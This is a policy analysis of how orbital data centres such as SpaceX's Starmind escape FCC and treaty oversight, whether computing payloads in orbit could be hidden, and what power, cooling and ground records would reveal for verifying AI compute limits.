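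In October 2025 the FCC proposed replacing its satellite rules, Part 25, with a new Part 100 to make licensing faster and more standardized. The proposal covered radio use, deadlines, debris and paperwork, and would not add a review of what a payload is for. The FCC still applied Part 25 to the mirror licence in July 2026. By November it had changed at least its rules on bonds, so SpaceX did not have to post a bond.

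A second proposal, *Spectrum Abundance for Weird Space Stuff*, from March 2026, would find frequencies for satellites that use radio for control rather than to sell communications, such as those that repair other satellites. It would make unusual missions easier to license, again without examining their purpose. The FCC had not adopted final rules by July, when it used a waiver to give Reflect Orbital its frequencies.

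The FCC has also been narrowing its environmental duties. It has long treated satellite licences as a category with no significant environmental effect. In August 2025 it argued that satellites are "extraterritorial activities" whose effects lie outside US jurisdiction, according to the law journal article *Who Owns the Night Sky* (2026). SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* reported on 1 October 2026 that the agency had voted for the exemption, eight weeks before it approved Starmind.

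Only one of these initiatives, a White House executive order of August 2025, addresses the activity itself. It gave the Commerce Department 150 days to propose a process for authorizing individual missions that the Outer Space Treaty covers but existing US rules do not clearly govern. An executive order cannot by itself give an agency powers that Congress has withheld, so a binding process would probably need a new law.

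Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Orbit* describes nearly a decade of efforts in Congress to pass comprehensive legislation on commercial space. The House of Representatives approved a bill in 2018 that would have put the Commerce Department in charge, but the Senate never passed it, and a similar bill from 2023 also failed to become law. On the day of the Starmind approval, the AAS still cited "the absence of another licensing agency" that could consider its concerns.

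### How Britain and Japan license satellites

Britain's space licence covers the activity rather than the radio, so a British satellite that communicated only by laser would still need one. The Outer Space Act 1986 requires a licence for launching a space object, operating one, or "any activity in outer space". The government must be satisfied that the activity will not endanger people or property, breach Britain's treaty obligations or impair its national security. It can also make inspection and testing of the operator's equipment a condition of the licence. The Space Industry Act 2018 applies a similarly broad definition to activities carried out from Britain.

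Japan reviews a satellite's function more closely. Under its 2016 law on space activities, anyone who controls a satellite from a facility in Japan needs a licence, and the government must consider what the owner will use the satellite for and how. It can refuse a licence if the purpose or method conflicts with the principles of Japanese space law or might hinder the country's compliance with the space treaties.

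Neither law sets limits on computing. A British or Japanese official could ask what a bank of processors was for, but the answer would come from the applicant, and the official would have no standard for deciding how much computing was too much. Still, both countries had the legal power to ask before anyone proposed data centres in orbit, and the FCC says it lacks that power.

### Whether the FCC does too little or too much

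Supporters of mission-by-mission authorization base their case on the duty of supervision in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. If the FCC supervises only the radio and the debris plan, and no other agency supervises the rest, it is hard to say who supervises the activity. Samantha Lawler, an astronomer, told Randolph that the mirror decision exposed "gigantic holes" in the rules for outer space. The executive order largely acknowledges this gap, since it calls for a process to handle activities that the treaty covers but US rules may not.

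Some of the FCC's critics think it already has the duty it disclaims. Conley's *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* quotes Jan Hasselman of the environmental law group Earthjustice, who says the law requires the FCC "to consider all the risks and impacts of these proposals". He is relying on the environmental review law, so even if he is right, the FCC would have to study pollution and the night sky, but not what the satellites compute.

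The space lawyer Laura Montgomery reads the treaty more narrowly. She argued before Congress in 2017 that Article VI does not oblige the United States to license every private activity in space, and that Congress may choose which ones need supervision. The text partly supports her, because it does not specify how closely a state must supervise. Her reading is less convincing where a state cannot find out what the activity is.

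The FCC has also arguably gone too far. In 2022, leaders of the House science committee from both parties asked it to postpone its five-year disposal rule, arguing that it lacked clear authority from Congress. The mirror ruling strengthens their argument. The FCC reasonably says debris matters to it because collisions threaten satellites that use radio. But its limit on casualties protects people on the ground from falling metal, which seems about as remote from radio as a beam of reflected sunlight. If a court applied the FCC's own reasoning to its debris rules, it might strike some of them down.

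Both criticisms could be right, since an agency can overreach on debris while nobody supervises the payload. The outcome for computing is much the same whichever side wins, because the FCC would need a new law to make a limit on computing power a licence condition. If it also lost its debris rules, it would have even less reason to ask what a satellite carries.

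## Could a computing payload in orbit stay hidden?

SpaceX told the FCC and the public that its Starmind satellites would be computers. Another owner might not disclose this, and no treaty requires a state to list the processors on a satellite. There seems to be no publicly known case of a hidden computing payload, so any answer is an inference from physics, how the four records work, and other things people have launched without disclosing them.

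A satellite small enough to be hard to track can power very little computing. Observers could easily see one with enough power for substantial computing, but they might not be able to tell that its purpose was computing.

### Why a limit on computing would have to include orbit

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would limit how much computing power a developer may use to train a model. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how states might verify such a limit. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would compare the two for a sample of chips. The scheme would also track chip sales, because a developer with a large stock of chips that inspectors didn't know about could avoid the inspections.

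In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) discuss restrictions on the reproduction of digital minds, meaning software with experiences or interests of its own, if such software is possible. They point out that these minds could multiply much faster than people. A regulator could hardly count them directly and would probably have to start by counting processors. Even a complete count would give only a rough ceiling on the number of minds, because nobody knows how much computing a mind needs.

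Either limit can cover only hardware whose location and owner the regulator knows. Little of the world's computing hardware is in orbit today, so a limit that ignored orbit would miss very little now, though it might miss a great deal later. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) reports that SpaceX's application specified 100 GW of AI computing capacity a year, while all US data centres together may need more than 100 GW by 2035. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, is more cautious in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). It expects orbit to hold no meaningful share of computing before 2030, but thinks much or even most new capacity could go there during the 2030s if launch costs fall far enough.

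Forethought also warns that AI developers could exploit uncertainty about which state has jurisdiction over a computer in space. The State of registry keeps jurisdiction over a satellite, and presumably over the processors inside it, so JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) overstates the problem when it argues that such computers enter a "legal vacuum". The National Law Review complains, more practically, that rules on AI generally assume somebody can audit the system, but an auditor cannot visit a satellite. Security assessments therefore rest on remote analysis and on what the operator attests.

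### The computers flown so far

Companies and governments are known to have put only small computers in orbit. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026), a paper on checking the decisions of AI aboard small satellites, describes two early projects. Hewlett Packard Enterprise installed its Spaceborne Computer-2 on the International Space Station in 2021, where commercial hardware ran protein-folding models and wildfire detection. The Italian company D-Orbit sells computing as a service on its ION spacecraft. According to Forethought, China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites by May 2026 and had run Qwen3, an Alibaba language model.

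The US start-up Starcloud launched its Starcloud-1 satellite in November 2025. Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026) describes it as a 60 kg box with five Nvidia graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI runs. One was an H100, a standard data-centre chip roughly 100 times more powerful than any computer previously flown. Starcloud used the satellite to train a language model on the works of Shakespeare. The company has since run computing jobs in orbit for Earth-observation and military satellites, and it plans a three-tonne satellite with 200 kW of power.

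Google followed on 1 October 2026 with a refrigerator-sized satellite containing four of its own AI chips. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports that the four chips have about the computing power of one server. They can run for only about 15 minutes before they have to cool down.

Even for this well-publicised launch, news reports differ on what the computer runs. WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) names Gemma, a model that Google publishes for anyone to use, while Scripps News names Gemini, Google's commercial model. Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* reports that Google has not detailed the workloads. The difference is probably due to loose reporting, but reporters could check only by asking Google.

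### Four gaps in the records

Records of a computer in orbit could be incomplete in four ways. The whole satellite could be undeclared. A declared satellite could carry a computer that its owner never mentioned. An owner could declare the computer but not what it runs. Or control of a declared computer could pass to somebody else. The table lists inferences about what each record would contain in each case.

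| Case | ITU filing | National licence | Tracking catalogue | UN Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared satellite | No entry | No entry, or a refusal | Probably an object, perhaps unnamed or listed as debris | No entry, as for about 15% of all satellites |
| Declared satellite, undeclared computer | No sign | No sign, unless the regulator asks about equipment | No sign | No sign |
| Declared computer, undeclared workload | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign |
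| Declared computer, new controller | No sign, unless the claim to the frequencies also changes hands | An entry if the owner asks for approval | No sign, unless the satellite moves | An entry only if a state reports the change |

The catalogue would probably include an undeclared satellite, as it did Swarm's satellites and Russia's Kosmos 2499, unless the United States owned the satellite and chose to leave it out.

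None of the four records is designed to reveal an undeclared computer on a declared satellite. The "general function" entry in the UN Register could stay unchanged and still be true, because a communications satellite with extra processors is still a communications satellite. Governments presumably fly such computers already, since military satellites process data and their owners rarely publish equipment lists. So an undeclared computer is not by itself evidence of wrongdoing.

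Even the satellite's operator may not know about an undeclared workload. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies can estimate how many operations a customer's job uses, but at that time they could not verify the job in detail without seeing the customer's code or data. The same should be true in orbit, where an operator might honestly report the total computing sold without knowing whether a customer was training a model or running one. A regulator could use that total to enforce a limit on computing power, but could not tell from it how many digital minds were running.

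Control of an orbiting computer can change through a sale, a theft or a debt. US rules require the seller to ask for approval, which puts the sale in the licence file, but the FCC's settlement with R2 Space shows that sellers do not always ask. Theft would leave no such record. Forethought considers ground stations and mission control the weak point of orbital data centres, and cites a 2022 attack on the ground equipment of the satellite company Viasat that disabled thousands of modems across Europe. Trackers would not notice an intruder who took over the computer without changing the satellite's orbit.

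Debt is already an issue for chips meant for orbit. Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs* reports that lenders put together a $43 billion loan package for SpaceX with its Nvidia chips as collateral, and that recovering chips from space would be difficult. If a borrower defaulted, its lenders might acquire rights over a computer they could not collect. Neither the State of registry nor the entry in the tracking catalogue would change.

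### How much power a small satellite can collect

A processor in orbit needs electricity, nearly always from sunlight, and almost all of that electricity turns into heat. Both the power supply and the cooling need surface area, so a computing satellite of a given power has a minimum size.

Sunlight near the Earth carries about 1,361 watts per square metre. Good solar cells convert roughly 30% of it. Swarm's first satellites had a largest face 10 cm on a side, which is 0.01 m², so cells covering the whole face and pointing straight at the Sun would supply:

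1,361 W/m² × 0.30 × 0.01 m² ≈ 4 W

An H100 can draw up to 700 W. The solar panel needed to run it continuously is much larger than Swarm's whole satellite:

700 W ÷ (1,361 W/m² × 0.30) ≈ 1.7 m²

The heat can leave only as infrared radiation, because there is no air to carry it away. The amount depends on the surface's temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and on its emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well it radiates. At 300 K, or 27°C, and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre gives off:

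0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 413 W

The processor therefore also needs about 1.7 m² of radiating surface. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so a 0.85 m² panel would be enough if neither side absorbed much heat from the Sun or the Earth.

The table applies the same calculation to larger satellites. The last column is an upper limit because it leaves out the power needed by everything else on board. The figure for a large communications satellite is typical of the geostationary ring, where such satellites generate roughly 15 to 25 kW.

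| Satellite | Electrical power | Solar cells needed | 700 W processors it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm's first satellites | 4 W | 0.01 m² | less than 1/100 |
| Google's 2026 test satellite | about 1 kW | 2.4 m² | 1 |
| Large communications satellite | about 20 kW | 49 m² | 28 |
| Starmind, as reported in November 2026 | up to 250 kW | 612 m² | 357 |

A satellite that did not need to compute all the time could store energy in a battery. With 4 W of power, one of Swarm's satellites could collect enough energy to run an H100 for about eight minutes a day, if it never passed through the Earth's shadow and used no power for anything else. It would also need room for the battery and a way to get rid of the heat.

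Launching many of these satellites wouldn't help much either. A thousand of them would have 4 kW of power in total, enough for five processors. Matching one 250 kW Starmind satellite would take about 61,000, more than three times the number of satellites working today. Trackers may struggle with a single thin satellite, but they would be very unlikely to miss a launch campaign of that size.

This argument applies to data-centre chips. A phone-grade processor can run on a few watts, and a tiny satellite could carry one and run a small model on it. The owner could also fit solar panels that unfold in orbit, but they would make the satellite larger and easier to track.

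### Starmind's power and cooling

Starmind shows what a large orbital computer would look like. Each satellite will carry a version of an Nvidia server rack. Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, reports that Nvidia and SpaceX redesigned the rack for orbit, and that it links 72 graphics processors with 36 general-purpose ones in a third of the space it takes up on the ground. According to New Atlas, the satellite will also have a large solar array and a smaller set of liquid-filled radiators, which point edge-on at the Sun so that they absorb little sunlight. The whole satellite will span 70 to 75 m.

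The published figures for Starmind's power and cooling changed during 2026. SpaceX's own page, *Starmind*, gave 150 kW of peak computing power in August. TechSpot had reported a radiator of up to 110 m² for this version in June. Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* described a 210 kW solar array and a 1,700-square-foot (158 m²) radiator. By November, Mediasat's *SpaceX could have 5 GW of AI data centers in orbit* put the computing payload at 250 kW, and New Atlas paired that figure with the earlier 110 m² radiator.

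The radiation formula gives a rough check on these combinations. The table shows how hot each radiator would have to be to radiate all the power from its two sides, again assuming an emissivity of 0.9 and no heat absorbed from outside.

| Power | Radiator panel | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kW | 110 m² | 67°C |
| 210 kW | 158 m² | 65°C |
| 250 kW | 110 m² | 113°C |

The first two combinations agree closely. If Elon Musk was counting both sides of the panel, they also fit his statement, reported by Mediasat, that an aluminium radiator in space can shed 1,300 W per square metre. The third needs a heat pump, because modern chips slow down at about 83 to 85°C, according to Forethought, and heat won't flow unaided from a chip to a hotter radiator. The 250 kW version probably has a larger radiator, perhaps 190 m². Even a radiator as hot as the chips would need to be about 150 m².

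Other published estimates don't fit together well. Jeff Pu, the analyst behind the Mediasat article, thinks each processor in the space rack will give off about 4,000 W, so 72 of them would produce 288 kW, more than the payload's stated 250 kW. He also expects about 10,000 racks to provide up to 5 GW, or up to 500 kW each. Outsiders are this unsure about a satellite that its maker advertises, so they would know much less about one whose owner disclosed nothing.

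Sources also disagree about how hard the cooling will be. *Data Centers in Space* (2026), a short assessment for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), concludes that space does not cool computers efficiently and that cooling at this scale is unproven. Large orbital data centres would also need bigger solar arrays than any that had been launched and assembled in space by April 2026. GAO considers small computers that process data gathered in space closer to maturity than large ones for training AI. The 15-minute limit on Google's satellite supports this caution.

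Forethought thinks that light carbon-fibre radiators could shed about 170 to 360 W per kilogram, against about 13 W for those on the International Space Station, but it acknowledges that nobody has flown such radiators at the necessary scale. If Forethought is right, radiators will become lighter and cheaper but not much smaller, because lighter materials do not change how much heat a square metre gives off at a given temperature. A powerful computer in orbit would therefore still be large, whichever of the two is right about cost.

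### Telling a computer from a communications satellite

A satellite of Starmind's size could not go unseen. One expert said in CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* that orbital data centres "would be visible from everybody's backyard". Forethought lists being "unusually easy to observe" among their weaknesses in war.

Recognising a satellite as a computer is harder. Measuring its heat would not be enough, because any satellite at a steady temperature gives off as much energy as it takes in. A communications satellite sends out part of that energy as radio waves, while a computer turns nearly all of it into heat. But the solar panels of both absorb far more sunlight than they convert into electricity, so the difference in total heat would be modest.

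A close photograph would probably help identify a satellite that does little except compute. Ian Dahl, a SpaceX engineer quoted by TechSpot, called the Starmind design simpler than a Starlink satellite because it does not need the same large antennas. A satellite with enormous solar panels, large radiators and hardly any antennas would be a strong candidate for a computer, and companies such as HEO Robotics already photograph satellites in orbit. But a satellite with ordinary antennas and some extra processors would look like an ordinary communications satellite.

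The power budget limits how much computing such a satellite could carry. A large communications satellite's 20 kW could run at most 28 H100 processors, which draw 700 W each, and only if its radios were switched off. Meta has trained a model on 16,384 H100s, according to Forethought. Matching that would take the entire power output of about 585 large communications satellites, slightly more than the number of active satellites in geostationary orbit.

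Large constellations in low orbit could hide more computing. Forethought thinks a single satellite, such as an upgraded Starlink, could in principle carry a few kilowatts of computing today. Ten thousand satellites with 3 kW each would provide 30 MW, enough for about 43,000 processors. There is no sign that any operator has secretly done this, but the tracking catalogue would not reveal it.

Slow links between satellites would also make it difficult to train a large AI model on such a constellation. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange updates at every step, and Forethought puts today's commercial laser links between satellites at 1 to 100 gigabits per second, far too slow for the largest models. Google proposes to solve this by flying satellites very close together, and Free Press Journal describes clusters of 81 within a radius of one kilometre. Trackers would be very unlikely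 to miss such a cluster, and few other missions would need one.

Running a trained model is much easier to spread across satellites than training one, because each satellite can answer requests by itself. If digital minds worked like today's models and each fitted on one satellite, a fleet could run many of them without flying in an unusual formation. A limit on training would therefore be easier to verify in orbit than a limit on the number of running minds, at least until links between distant satellites improve.

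### The tardigrades on Beresheet

A reviewer could ask what is inside a satellite before it flies, but the supplier usually provides the answer. The Israeli Moon lander Beresheet shows how this can go wrong. The non-profit SpaceIL launched it from Florida in February 2019, and it crashed on the Moon that April. It carried an archive of human knowledge, etched mostly on thin nickel discs, from the Arch Mission Foundation, a US non-profit.

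In August 2019 the foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack, revealed that the archive also contained thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years without water. SpaceIL had agreed to carry the archive, but Spivack said the foundation had not told SpaceIL about the tardigrades. The officials who reviewed the mission before launch are therefore very unlikely to have considered them.

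The public learned about the tardigrades because Spivack chose to disclose them. Their case is fairly good evidence that a supplier can add something to a declared payload without the satellite's owner or the launching States noticing. It is weaker evidence about computers, because dried animals use no power and produce no heat, whereas a large processor needs wiring, cooling and a share of the satellite's electricity. The engineers who assembled the satellite would almost certainly notice it. Someone could more plausibly hide a computer from regulators than from the satellite's builder, who would have to agree to keep it secret or be the one hiding it.

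### Traces on the ground

Building and using an orbital computer involves many people and companies, and most of them keep their own records. Those records might reveal more than the four official ones do.

Chip sales are probably the most useful evidence of a computing payload. Few companies make advanced AI processors, and an order for thousands of them is hard to hide. Lenders who accept chips as collateral also have a strong reason to know where they are. Sales records would be much less helpful for a small payload such as Starcloud-1, which contained only five graphics processors. The sale of a rack built for space would be a clear sign, but the lack of one would prove little, because an operator could fly chips of a generation it already uses on the ground, as Google did after testing them in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis.

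Launch companies also publish some of what they carry. SpaceX's deployment schedule listed Google's satellite as "Project Suncatcher M1" and showed its release about 61 minutes after lift-off, according to Free Press Journal. It was one of 130 payloads on the rocket. Google nicknamed the satellite MVP, so anyone comparing documents would need to know that both names refer to the same object. A manifest can link a tracked object to its owner, but its description of the payload, like the one in a licence, comes from the customer.

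A computer in orbit also has to send its results somewhere. Starmind's will travel by laser through Starlink, so the relay operator would know which satellites were sending data and how much. If a satellite declared as a weather camera exchanged data around the clock with an AI company, the relay operator might become suspicious. But text answers take up little data, so the volume of traffic would reveal less about a language model than about a camera. *Glass Box at Orbit* assumes that an orbital data centre would work on its own for 86 minutes of each orbit, so an inspector watching a ground station might see very little of what it did.

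People who know about a computing payload could also reveal it. Engineers change jobs, investors want reports and customers need to know what they are buying, so a company that sells computing to the public would have great trouble keeping its satellites secret. Starcloud, for example, had raised $200 million by March 2026, according to Observer, and could hardly have done so without telling anyone what it was building.

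These traces are much weaker for governments, which can order chips through contractors, launch on their own rockets and work without customers or outside investors. They also have lawful reasons for secrecy. The University of Virginia's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* recommends orbital data centres partly as separate infrastructure for "critical national security workloads", and says that China is making its Three-Body constellation part of a military and intelligence strategy. Any hidden computing payload that is discovered will probably belong to a government. If so, a limit on computing would depend on states disclosing equipment that they tend to keep secret.

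The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wants operators to publish the number of satellites they have, their orbits, their radio use and the ground stations they depend on. This would help identify undeclared satellites and, to some extent, changes of control, but the list does not include the processors on board. The National Law Review suggests certification before launch and remote attestation, in which a computer sends a signed report of the software it is running. This could help verify a declared workload, but it would not reveal a hidden computer, because nobody would know to request a report from it.

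If an inspector counted a satellite's processors just before launch, the count would remain a valid upper limit for the rest of the satellite's life unless another spacecraft brought more. Inspections of data centres on the ground lack this advantage because an owner can quietly add chips afterwards. Nobody can yet visit a satellite to replace its chips, and GAO describes servicing by other satellites as underdeveloped. Trackers would also have a good chance of seeing such a visit. Without replacements, Forethought estimates that an orbital data centre would lose about 9% of its processors a year, or 38% over five years.
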